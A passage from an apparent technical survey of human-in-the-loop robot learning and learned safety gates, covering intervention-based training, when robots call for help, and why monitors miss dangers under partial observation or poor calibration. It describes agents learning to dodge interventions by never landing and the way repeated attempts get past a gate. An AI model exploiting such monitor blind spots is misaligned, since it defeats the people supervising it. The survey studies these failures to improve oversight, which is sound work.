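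HG-DAgger assumes that the supervisor reacts in time and that the corrections are worth copying. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) does not require good corrections. Its example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. An agent that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, when it should learn not to get so close. RLIF therefore gives the action just before an intervention a reward of −1 and every other action a reward of 0. The agent needs no task reward, and uses reinforcement learning to look for behaviour that rarely leads the supervisor to intervene.

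This works only if people intervene more often when the agent is doing badly. In most of the simulations, the supervisor intervened about 95% of the time when a reference Q-function rated the supervisor's action better than the agent's by more than a set margin, and about 5% of the time otherwise. The table gives results for a simulated two-legged walker, scaled so that a reference expert scores 100.

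| Supervisor's own score | RLIF, interventions based on Q | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 |
| About 70 | 99.7 | 75.6 | 44.8 |
| About 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |

With the weakest supervisor, the agent walked well if interventions were well timed and was useless otherwise. But the simulated supervisor could judge walking much better than it could walk, because its Q-function was separate from its policy. When Luo and colleagues made the Q-function less accurate, the agent did worse. People can also often judge a task better than they can do it, and many who can't land a plane can recognise a bad landing. With a real person supervising, a robot arm learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and succeeded every time.

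HIL-SERL, introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), keeps the task reward and uses the supervisor's corrections as extra data. According to *ReF-HIL* (2026), it stores demonstrations and corrections in buffers of past experience (replay buffers). It then trains on them with an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions another controller chose. A poor correction does less harm than in HG-DAgger because the task reward can show that it didn't help. This matters because Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections were better than the robot's own action only 52–70% of the time.

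HIL-SERL assumes that someone can define a reward for the task and that an operator is available throughout training. Liu and colleagues studied when operators had to step in. Sometimes the arm was exploring normally and was about to hit an obstacle. At other times, wrong Q-values kept sending it away from its target, which wasted time but was not dangerous.

### Why avoiding emergency stops is not enough

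An agent can learn less from an emergency stop than from a correction, because a stop marks the behaviour as unacceptable and ends the run without showing what to do instead. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) demonstrates this problem with a simulated lunar lander. The supervisor stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained with RLIF learned to avoid every stop by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

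The agent had solved the problem it was given. Let d(s, a) be the share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted, and let φ(s, a) be the probability of a stop. The policy's rate of stops is

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

The possible values of d form a polytope, a solid with flat sides. Because I is a weighted sum, the policies with the fewest stops make up one face of the polytope, which can be anything from a whole side to a single corner. If the supervisor stops every action except the best one, the face is a single point, and avoiding stops is enough to find the best policy. If the supervisor stops only one action in one state, the face contains a huge number of policies, many of them useless.

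Pronovost and colleagues' method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), chooses among these policies by staying close to a prior policy π₀. The prior usually comes from behaviour cloning, and has some grasp of the task but does it badly. RIFT maximises

E[Σ γᵗ (−φ(s, a) − ω · KL(π ‖ π₀))]

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the prior's, and ω sets how heavily that difference is penalized. For a single choice, the best policy multiplies each option's prior probability by e^(−φ/ω) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

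Suppose ω is 0.1, only crashing leads to a stop, and the prior crashes 60% of the time, lands 30% and hovers 10%. The weight of crashing falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00003. The new policy lands 75% of the time and hovers 25%, the same three-to-one ratio as in the prior. RLIF corresponds to a prior that gives every option equal probability, so it would land and hover equally often.

In an idealised setting, Pronovost and colleagues prove that RIFT never causes more stops than the prior did. The proof does not cover success at the task. They also show that if several policies avoid stops equally well, no rule for choosing among them is right for every task, because for each of these policies, some reward function makes another one better. Choosing well therefore requires further information, which RIFT takes from the prior.

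Pronovost and colleagues tested both methods on the lander with a simulated supervisor that reacted late or made mistakes. The table gives the share of successful landings after training.

| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 62% | 99% |
| Stops come 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses a due stop 99% of the time, at each step | 20% | 95% |
| False stops in 80% of otherwise good runs | 47% | 92% |
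| False stops in 99% of otherwise good runs | 59% | 61% |

False stops do more damage than missed stops because they end the run. A missed stop only weakens the average penalty, but an agent stopped in nearly every good run rarely experiences a landing.

RIFT fails when the prior adds no information beyond the interventions. One such prior, a policy trained only to avoid interventions, landed almost half the time, and RIFT hardly changed its success rate. RIFT also can't guarantee that an agent will avoid a danger the supervisor ignores. When the supervisor reacted only to the lander's horizontal motion, some RIFT agents crashed into the ground.

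Another failure depends on how the programmer records a stop. If the learning algorithm treats it as the true end of the task, the agent loses all the reward it might have earned afterwards. In one test this made the agent avoid stops at the expense of landing, even with the penalty set to zero. RIFT therefore ends the run but still counts the estimated value of the next state. All these experiments used simulated supervisors, so they don't show how RIFT performs when real people use the stop button.

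### Calling a person within a budget

Supervisors' interventions can also teach a machine when to hand over control. Kelly and colleagues recorded how much several copies of the agent's policy disagreed each time the expert took over, and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. In simulation, the trained agent had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in states with disagreement below the threshold, and 7.5 when it started in states above it. They proposed switching to a more cautious controller when disagreement exceeds the threshold.

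ThriftyDAgger uses a similar measure to call a person. Hoque and colleagues designed it for cases where one person looks after many robots and can't watch them all. It scores the unfamiliarity and risk that trigger its calls as follows:

novelty(s) = average variance of the actions that several copies of the policy propose

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

Here Q estimates the discounted probability that the robot will complete the task. The robot needs both scores because some familiar moments are still hard, such as bringing a fork close to someone's mouth.

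The user sets a budget, for example calls on 1% of time steps. The novelty threshold is then set so that only 1% of the states visited so far score above it, and the risk threshold is set the same way. Because the 1% applies to each score separately, the total can be higher. In a simulated task where an arm puts a ring over a peg, novelty triggered calls on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, which together is almost twice the budget.

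| Method | Success without help (of 100) | Success with help (of 20) | Human actions per successful training episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 | 13.2 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 12 | 35.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 18 | 7.8 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 | 43.6 |

ThriftyDAgger did better than a person who chose when to intervene, but it used about twice as many human actions, so the extra training data may explain some of its lead. The amount of help can't explain the whole lead, because the version without the novelty score used 35.1 human actions and succeeded only 49 times.

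In a further study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks in 350 time steps, while the person played a card-matching game between calls for help. With HG-DAgger, the robots completed 5.1 tasks, even though the person had no game to play and watched all three. This is good evidence for having robots call for help when one person supervises several of them. A person watching a single robot might do much better.

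### Learning from people's opinions of the calls

A budget limits how often the machine requests human help, but doesn't make the requests well timed. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan train the gate on people's opinions of its requests. Their method, AGSA, is based on the assumption that people judge a request more reliably when they can examine it than when they have to decide in real time whether to take over.

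When the gate calls, the person first marks whether the call was justified. They then take control for a few steps (four in the main experiments) and say whether this stretch went better than their previous one. A reward model learns from these comparisons, and the gate's own reward is

r_gate = (was the call justified?) + 0.03 × (sum of learned rewards over the stretch)

The gate learns one Q-value for calling and another for not calling, and calls when the first is higher. The agent gets a reward of −1 for the action before a call, as in RLIF, and doesn't copy the person's driving.

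Xue and colleagues tested AGSA with students who had little or no experience with the driving simulator, and added random delays to the controls. PVP, one of the fully supervised methods compared with AIM, learns from both the person's actions and the agent's.

| Method | Steps involving a person (of 20,000) | Safety violations in training | Test drives completed | Safety violations per test drive |
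|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 20,000 | 64 | 17% | 6.1 |
| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 19% | 3.9 |
| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 40% | 5.8 |

AGSA produced the best driver with the least human time. Its agent committed more violations per test drive than RLIF's but also earned about 55% more reward per drive, so the two agents had similar numbers of violations per unit of reward.

Xue and colleagues also prove that, while the gate is in use, the combined system's return is at least that of the better of the person and the agent, minus 2ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest error in the learned reward. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, and an error of 0.001 allows a shortfall of 20. The bound is therefore reassuring only if the learned reward is extremely accurate.

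A call for help is also wasted if the person can't help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a policy on records of how helpful past interventions were and how much progress the robot made alone. The policy reduced unnecessary alerts and helped novice operators without making experts less effective.

### Proofs about asking for help

These experiments leave open whether an agent can ever ask less often and remain safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell treat this as a mathematical problem. At each step, the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has a probability μ of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent never observes μ, and its chance of getting through all T steps is the product of these probabilities. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own:

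regret = Π μ(mentor's action) − Π μ(agent's action)

The agent can learn only if advice carries over between similar situations. The paper assumes that if the agent faces input x and takes the mentor's action for another input x′, the chance of staying safe falls by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

This is not enough by itself. Suppose the inputs are random points on a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, either "left" or "right" is completely safe, and the other action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Knowing which action is safe in one section gives no information about the next. An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about 450,000 of its guesses will be wrong. Its chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive. Plaut and colleagues prove that,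 in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero faces almost certain catastrophe as the number of steps, T, grows.

Their positive result adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that agree with the mentor's answers. It asks at randomly chosen steps, and also whenever the current input is too far from every earlier question to which the mentor gave the action it now plans to take. With constants and logarithms left out, the bounds are

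regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))

number of questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions of the input. As T grows, the regret and the share of steps with a question both fall to zero, but the fall is very slow when n is large. If the constants were 1, an agent with one-dimensional inputs would ask on 10% of a million steps. With ten dimensions, it would ask on 72%. A small camera image has thousands of dimensions, although a good internal description of it may need far fewer.

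*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to tasks where actions permanently change what happens next. The agent earns nearly the maximum possible reward per step while asking for help less and less often.

### When the gate fails to call

Any gate that decides when to call a person, including AIM, can miss a danger while nobody is watching. AGSA's design makes such misses hard to correct. People mark whether the gate's calls were justified, which corrects false alarms, but they don't mark the moments when it should have called and didn't. The gate can learn about those moments only through the reward model, which learned from stretches of human driving. Xue and colleagues found that this model generalises poorly to the agent's own actions.

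One reply is to combine several warning signs. ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate is unreliable in unfamiliar states, but its novelty score should trigger a call for human help there. Dangerous states that have become familiar are harder to catch, because only the risk estimate can trigger the call. Xue and colleagues point out that a dangerous place stops looking unfamiliar after a few visits. In their driving example, a gate based on disagreement did not trigger while the car was pointing the wrong way.

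Another reply is that robots could call people more often, since an unnecessary call only takes up time. But ThriftyDAgger's thresholds depend on how much time people have, not on how much harm a missed call would do. Hoque and colleagues suggest a smaller budget for calls at night, when fewer operators are available, although the robots' work would be no safer then.

The random questions in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm are a partial answer, because some of them come at moments the agent considers safe. But random checks are a weak way to catch rare dangers. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the gate let through 9,882, two of them dangerous. Checking a random 1% of the allowed actions would have only about a 2% chance of including at least one dangerous action.

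Defenders of letting the robot call for help can also answer that people assigned to watch constantly still miss problems, especially when they are tired or watching several robots. Calling should be compared with real supervision under those conditions.

The most cautious designs keep a separate way for people to step in, such as the last-resort override of Lin and colleagues. In *HiL-ResRL*, the operator can trigger an emergency reset when the robot reaches a dangerous state that corrections can't fix. If the system fails to call for help, these safeguards work only while someone is there to use them, and being there takes up some of the time that people were supposed to save by waiting for a call.

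## What the gate can observe and what the supervisor can observe

When a supervisor steps in because of something the robot's sensors missed, such as the sound of a straining motor, the intervention data record the takeover but not the reason for it. A gate trained on these data has to reproduce the decision from the robot's sensor readings, which may not be enough. A gate can also receive measurements that the supervisor never had, such as the exact force on a gripper.

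| Input | Human supervisor | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Sight and hearing, often from a better position than the camera's, but usually no sense of the forces on the robot | Whatever the designer connects, such as cameras, touch sensors or motor readings |
| History | Whatever they remember of the run | Often only the latest image or a few recent ones |
| Proposed action | Often visible only once the movement has begun | The exact action, before it runs |
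| Goal | Known, including preferences that nobody wrote down | Only what the training data or an extra input conveys |
| Time to decide | About a tenth of a second at best | Often a few milliseconds |

Motor readings can reveal things that cameras don't show. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a robot arm sorts objects that look identical but weigh either 50 or 350 grams. The operator who demonstrates the task feels no force through the controls. The trained policy receives camera images and a record of commanded and actual movements, and it can infer an object's weight from the difference between the commanded and actual movements as the arm lifts. A gate could use the same record.

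A gate can also keep a record of recent steps, like the one that Teegavarapu and colleagues use to model when people step in. Knowledge of the goal is harder to supply. The filter of Agrawal and colleagues takes a picture of the unwanted result, and it kept the robot farther away when the labeled examples behind its threshold covered a wider area. The gate for coding agents in *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) receives the task, the history and the proposed action, and it can pause the work to ask the user about a missing preference. (Designers of some other gates for coding agents withhold information on purpose.)

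The agent may also know things that its supervisor doesn't. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives the example of a software agent that has read a codebase and found possible failures that its supervisor can't see.

### Three views of the same Atari game

In the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, the person, the gate and the agent each observed the game differently. The person watched slowed video. The gate, called the Blocker, received the proposed action and one colour image of 105 by 80 pixels, with no memory of earlier images. In Pong and Road Runner, the agent received a grey image of 42 by 42 pixels, about a fifth as many as the Blocker received, but it had a memory that carried information between steps. In Space Invaders, the agent received the last four grey images, each 84 by 84 pixels.

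A single image can't show movement. This hardly mattered in Pong, where the paddle's position and the proposed move were enough to judge the danger. In Road Runner, the danger also depended on how fast the coyote was closing in. The missing speed information may be one reason the Blocker still failed to prevent some deaths, even after the researchers corrected its labels. The experiment can't show whether it was, because every Blocker had the same kind of input.

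The agent also received a less detailed image than the gate did, so the gate could block an action because of something missing from the agent's input. The agent would then have had trouble learning to avoid that action.

### When the reason for a decision is off camera

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) shows what happens when a robot learns from a person who had information the robot lacked. The robot had to pick up a block with whichever hand was nearer, but the block started outside its camera's view. The researchers recorded demonstrations in three ways and tested each trained policy 30 times.

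| What the operator did | Correct arm chosen | Block picked up and placed |
|---|---|---|
| Stood nearby and saw the block directly | 50% | 33% |
| Used the robot's camera view, but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Made the robot lean over and look before choosing | 100% | 60% |

Guessing would pick the correct arm half the time. More recordings of the first two kinds would not help, because the choice of arm would still look random. The experiment trained policies, not gates, but a supervisor who steps in because of something off camera would create the same problem for a gate.

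Human supervisors can't observe everything either. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes people who see only part of what an AI system does and judge the rest from their beliefs about its behavior. Their labels can therefore be wrong even when the machine's sensors recorded what happened.

### Estimation gaps and the wax experiment

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) distinguishes two ways a gate's sensors can fall short. In an estimation gap, the observations don't reveal whether the system is unsafe now. In a prediction gap, they reveal a failure once it has happened but don't allow the gate to predict it.

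In an experiment on an estimation gap, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax counted as overheated above 72°C, and an infrared camera can measure its temperature but an ordinary camera can't. Two latent safety filters were trained on 180 recordings, one using only colour images and the other using both colour and infrared. The agent's own policy was to leave the pan on the hotplate, so only an override could prevent overheating. In 20 trials each, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17.

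The camera-only filter often took over early enough, but its fallback left the pan where it was. A simulation by the same researchers suggests why. A vehicle starts inside a hot region and must leave before it overheats, but colour images show the damage only after it has left. With infrared, the filter learned to drive out quickly. Without infrared, it learned to avoid visible damage by keeping the vehicle inside, where it overheated.

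### Measuring what an observation reveals

Kim and colleagues measure estimation gaps with mutual information, the amount by which an observation X reduces uncertainty about a label Y, which here is "safe" or "unsafe":

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y), the entropy of the label, measures the uncertainty before the observation, and H(Y | X) measures what remains afterwards. Dividing I by H(Y) gives a score from 0, for an observation that provides no information about safety, to 1, for one that fully determines the label. For example, if 20% of states are unsafe, H(Y) is 0.72 bits. If seeing an image reduces the uncertainty to 0.56 bits, the score is (0.72 − 0.56) / 0.72, or 0.22.

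The table gives the scores for the wax experiment and for a second experiment, in which the robot poured rice and had a touch sensor instead of an infrared camera.

| Observation | Wax: score | Wax: accuracy | Rice: score | Rice: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 0.221 | 87.0% | 0.962 | 99.4% |
| Infrared or touch sensor | 0.801 | 96.9% | 0.221 | 83.8% |
| Both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 0.968 | 99.5% |

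Because most states were safe, the accuracy figures overstate how well the colour camera judged the wax. When safe and unsafe states count equally, its accuracy falls to 62.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The scores are lower bounds. The remaining uncertainty is hard to calculate directly, so Kim and colleagues estimate it from the errors of a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output. A low score can therefore mean that the image lacks the information, that the encoder dropped it, or that the classifier failed to find it.

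### Prediction gaps and the rice experiment

In the rice experiment, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or filled with rice. The camera shows spilled rice clearly, which explains the camera-only model's score of 0.962, but it can't show whether the bottle is full until the rice comes out. Kim and colleagues let the arm tip a filled bottle 50 times and recorded each model's predicted chance of a spill for the movement that caused it. The camera-only model put the chance below 20% for more than half of these movements, while the model with a touch sensor did so only once.

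Since the information score did not reveal this problem, they also tested how well each model predicted safety 16 steps ahead. Overall accuracy was 98.2% for the camera-only model and 98.5% for the one with touch, but when the two disagreed, the model with touch was right about 75% of the time. Most moments are easy to judge with either set of sensors, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on the hard ones.

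### Why lookalike states force errors

Tilting a full bottle is dangerous and tilting an empty one is harmless, but a gate that can't distinguish the bottles has to treat them alike. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, turn this into a general limit. For a single action, let α be the chance that the gate allows it in the dangerous state, and β the chance that the gate blocks it in the safe state. Let δ be the total variation distance between the observations in the two states, which is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. Then

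α + β + δ ≥ 1

The gate's chance of allowing the action can't differ between the two states by more than the observations do. If the observations are identical, a gate that allows at most 5% of the dangerous tilts must block at least 95% of the harmless ones. More pictures of the bottle don't help if they are all the same.

Two states can also look alike to a gate because the encoder dropped a difference that the sensors recorded. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (November 2026), Mootz, Amani and Akhavian measure how many false alarms this can cause. A gate that works from latents must make the same decision whenever the latent and the proposed action are the same. Recorded latents are almost never equal, so the researchers group similar latents and actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe actions that fall in a cell containing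 at least one dangerous action.

For example, a record of 100 safe and 20 dangerous actions might fall into four cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 15 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 13 |

Cells B, C and D each contain a dangerous action, so the overlap is (30 + 15 + 5) / 100, or 50%. A gate that makes one decision per cell and must catch every dangerous action in the record has to block these three cells, including all their safe actions. It can allow every other cell, so the overlap is the lowest false alarm rate such a gate can achieve on these data.

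Catching the two dangerous actions in cell B causes 30 false alarms. A gate that let both actions through could cut its false alarms from 50 to 20. A better encoder might remove this tradeoff. If it kept a detail that put the two dangerous actions in their own cell, the overlap would fall to 20% with no misses.

The bound doesn't apply to a trained classifier that can make different decisions within a cell. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells, and would fall to zero if every action had its own cell. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders with the same number of cells, but not for predicting how many false alarms a working gate will produce.

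### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

The camera-only model underestimated the probability of spills, so Kim and colleagues made its gate more cautious using conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from examples of known failures. For each of the 50 recorded spills, they took the highest spill probability the model had predicted for the movement. They wanted the gate to miss at most 12% of spills, so they set the threshold at the sixth-lowest of these values.

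If a new spill comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore 6/51, or just under 12%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor.

The threshold was 0.02 for the camera-only gate and 0.24 for the gate with touch. Each gate then had 50 trials with a filled bottle and 50 with an empty one.

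| Gate | Filled bottle: pour allowed (misses) | Empty bottle: pour blocked (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 82% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 40% |

Both gates came close to the 12% target, but the camera-only gate raised twice as many false alarms. Its two error rates add up to 96%, about what the limit of Wan and colleagues implies for a gate that can't distinguish the bottles. (Their limit would be 100%, and the difference is well within the chance variation of 50 trials.)

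Calibrating on safe examples instead, as in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), can limit false alarms, but the guarantee then doesn't cover misses. With n recorded failures, the lowest miss rate calibration can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). Fifty spills can therefore support a limit of about 2%, while a limit of 0.1% would need 999.

The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so it weakens if the agent can try again after a refusal. Wan and colleagues calculate that if a gate has an independent 5% chance of allowing each dangerous action, ten attempts give a 40% chance that at least one gets through.

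### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The guarantee also depends on new failures resembling the old ones. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated drones in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*. In one test, a person watched videos of 200 flights and stopped the 45 that seemed about to miss an opening. The gate then compared new camera images with those from the stopped flights, taking 0.4 to 24 milliseconds per image depending on the compression method. The miss rate stayed within the limit for all four methods, but the false alarm rate varied.

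In another test, the drone had to avoid pillars on two sides of a room, and the gate had a 5% miss limit. When the calibration data included crashes on both sides, the miss rate stayed near 5% even if the share of flights starting on each side changed. When the data came from flights on only one side, the miss rate rose sharply as more flights started on the other side.

Using a gate can change which failures occur. The original drone crashed in 52% of flights. Feldman and colleagues made its planner avoid the flagged region at all times, but it still crashed in 32%, now often at the corners of obstacles. When the drone instead flew normally and switched to a backup only after a warning, the crash rate fell to 14%. This kept the flights before each warning similar to those in the calibration data.

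*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) acknowledges the same problem, since its gate may switch controllers differently in use than during data collection. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) requires a new calibration or a separate bound whenever a filter calibrated on whole runs changes.

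### Three encoders compared

Researchers can compare encoders by calibrating their gates to the same miss rate and then measuring their false alarms. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian did this with a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a U-shaped maze. The maze contains a randomly placed block that only the camera shows, while other sensors report the ball's position and speed. If the gate refuses an action, the ball brakes. The researchers calibrated three gates to miss 2% of dangerous actions. The first used the latent of an ordinary world model, the second used the latent of a world model that also learned to predict safety labels, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

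| Source of the gate's latent | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Misses among dangers caused by the block | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a gate, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of its runs ended in a collision, compared with 7% with the separate encoder.

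All three gates missed about 2% of dangerous actions overall, but the first missed 15.3% of those that were dangerous because of the block. A gate can therefore meet a limit on its average miss rate and still miss a much larger share of one kind of dangerous action. A test of whether each gate could detect the block used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, with the same action dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The first gate decided both scenes correctly in none of the pairs, while the gate with the separate encoder did so in 86% of them.

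The block was visible in the images that all three encoders received, so the ordinary world model had lost that information. These results come from one maze and one world model, and adding safety labels to the world model's training might help more elsewhere.

### What each remedy can recover

A separate safety encoder takes the original image as input, so it can recover information that the first encoder dropped. A more cautious threshold can't recover that information, so it reduces misses only by adding false alarms.

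Extra sensors can help a filter even when they are available only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a third wax filter that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, even though its information score was 0.15, no better than the camera-only filter's. It appears to have learned from the extra training how lifting affects the temperature, so its fallback worked. It still couldn't detect when the wax was about to overheat. It took over at about 67°C on average, with a standard deviation of about 4°C, while the filter with an infrared camera took over at about 71°C, with a standard deviation of 1.5°C.

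*Learning When and How to Intervene* similarly uses hindsight, labeling each training decision based on what happened next and whether the task succeeded. The gate won't have this information in use, but training on these labels can teach it which early signs tend to precede failure. However, each record shows only what followed the action that ran, so even with hindsight nobody knows whether an override would have worked better.

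None of these remedies can recover information the sensors didn't record. An encoder computes its latent from the observation, so every encoder gives the same latent to two states that produce the same observation. A gate can learn from extra training data how often bottles are full, but it can't determine whether a particular bottle is full if full and empty bottles produce the same observation.

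How much this matters depends on the hidden quantity. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows that if the quantity's effect on safety has a known limit, the gate can use a fixed margin that covers the worst case. The paper also constructs a system in which a hidden quantity grows without limit and makes the system less and less safe, while the latent stays constant. The world model predicts this latent perfectly, so a monitor that looks for prediction errors finds none. No gate or monitor that uses only the latent and the executed actions can detect the failure, because a safe run would give it the same inputs.

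The remaining option is to collect new information. That can mean adding a touch sensor, or making the robot lean over and look, as in the test with the hidden block. Sometimes a longer record is enough, because earlier observations can help estimate a hidden quantity. A single image doesn't show how hot the wax is, but a gate that tracked how long the pan had been on the hotplate could make a reasonable estimate.

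### Separating missing information from poor learning

A gate can also make mistakes when its input contains everything it needs. In the maze, the same small classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions when it received the ball's speed and the exact positions of the ball and the block, but 16.1% when it received the separate encoder's latent. The exact values determine whether an action is safe, so missing information can't explain the higher figure. The classifier had learned to use the latent better than the exact values.

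One way to separate the two causes is to give people the same input as the machine. Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, did something similar with small robots that push boxes into a bin. They first trained policies on demonstrations by an operator who could see the whole workspace, then on demonstrations by an operator who saw only the live video from the robot's camera. Every policy they tested did substantially better with the second set.

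Road Runner would be a good setting for a similar test of gates. Researchers could record many states and proposed actions, then run each action in the game to see whether it led to a death. One group of people would rate the danger of each action after watching the slowed video. Another group would rate it from the Blocker's input alone, a single 105 by 80 image and the proposed action. A Blocker trained on the first group's ratings would then rate the same kind of actions, and the researchers would compare all three at the same false alarm rate.

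Suppose people who saw video missed 1% of the deadly actions, people who saw single images missed 7%, and the Blocker missed 9%. Six of the Blocker's eight extra percentage points would then come from its input, and two from how it learned. If the people who saw single images also missed only 1%, all eight would come from how it learned. A network can pick up details in an image that people overlook, so the researchers should also train a second Blocker on the same ratings, using the last four images instead of one. If the second Blocker missed far fewer deadly actions, the first had lacked information about movement.

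## How a gate takes on the errors and habits of its human teachers

Even a gate that observes everything its supervisor observes can learn the wrong rule, because it learns only from the supervisor's decisions. People sometimes stop a safe action or miss a dangerous one. They react late, and they may trust a robot too much or too little. Supervisors also disagree, and some dangers are so rare that they never appear in the recorded data.

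More data helps with random errors but not with consistent ones. A supervisor's occasional wrong button presses partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but if the supervisor always brakes too early beside parked cars, the gate learns that habit more precisely with more examples.

### Wrong labels and what people expect of the robot

To count wrong labels, researchers have to know what would have happened if nobody had stepped in. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) knew this because they planned the robot's paths in advance. Sixty people each watched an arm place 64 coloured shapes into matching holes, and could grab the arm and redirect it. They wrongly believed the arm was learning from them. Without intervention, the planned paths would succeed in 75% of trials for half the participants and in 25% for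 the other half.

People corrected 9.8% of the placements that the competent robot would have got right, compared with 2.0% for the weak robot. They also stepped in sooner with the competent robot. When the arm moved efficiently, the competent robot had about 14% of its path left at the first correction, and the weak one had about 5%. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the competent robot and be slow to correct it. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a weak one the benefit of the doubt. A gate trained on such data would learn a different rule depending on which robot the supervisors watched.

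The paper also reports that people missed 11.3% of the weak robot's failures and only 2.8% of the competent robot's, but these figures don't fit the others. Each person with the weak robot saw 48 planned failures and 16 successes. Missing 11.3% of the failures means missing 5.4 of them, so failures would make up about a quarter of the trials that the person left alone. The paper gives that share as 4.1%. The numbers agree if the paper swapped the labels for the miss rate and this share, because missing 4.1% of 48 failures means missing two, which is 11% of the uncorrected trials. The competent robot's miss rate would then be 7.1%, so people would have overlooked a larger share of its failures than of the weak robot's, as the trust hypothesis predicted. The result on needless corrections doesn't depend on whether the labels were swapped.

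The researchers cleaned the Road Runner labels by looking for frames where the network's prediction differed from the supervisor's label. This method works best on occasional mistakes. Once a network has learned a supervisor's consistent habit, its predictions match the labels that habit produced, so the check would miss them.

### Late reactions

A late takeover mislabels the moments before it. If a car drifts for three seconds before the supervisor takes the wheel, the log records the drift as allowed and only the last instant as dangerous.

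In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured the damage from late interventions using a simulated humanoid and an artificial supervisor whose tolerance for error they could set. They trained policies with HG-DAgger on three data sets of equal size. Early terminations averaged 2.14 with short delays, 4.33 with average ones and 6.69 with long ones. The experiment tested agents rather than gates, but a gate would learn from the same misplaced labels.

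Their remedy is to ask supervisors afterwards how late they were, on a scale from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (a crash that has already happened or that the supervisor could not prevent). The method treats the answer as the amount of error the person was tolerating, which makes some stretches of driving comparable. Suppose one stretch ended in a takeover at level 3, and another passed without a takeover under a supervisor at level 2. The first was worse, because it contained more than 3 units of error and the second no more than 2. If the second supervisor had been at level 4, the method could not rank the two, because that supervisor might have overlooked a larger error. A network learns a cost for each state and action from many of these comparisons, and the agent then avoids high-cost actions.

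People supervised a simulated car on a crowded four-lane road. A run ended early if the car hit another vehicle or left the road.

| Method | Runs that ended early | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
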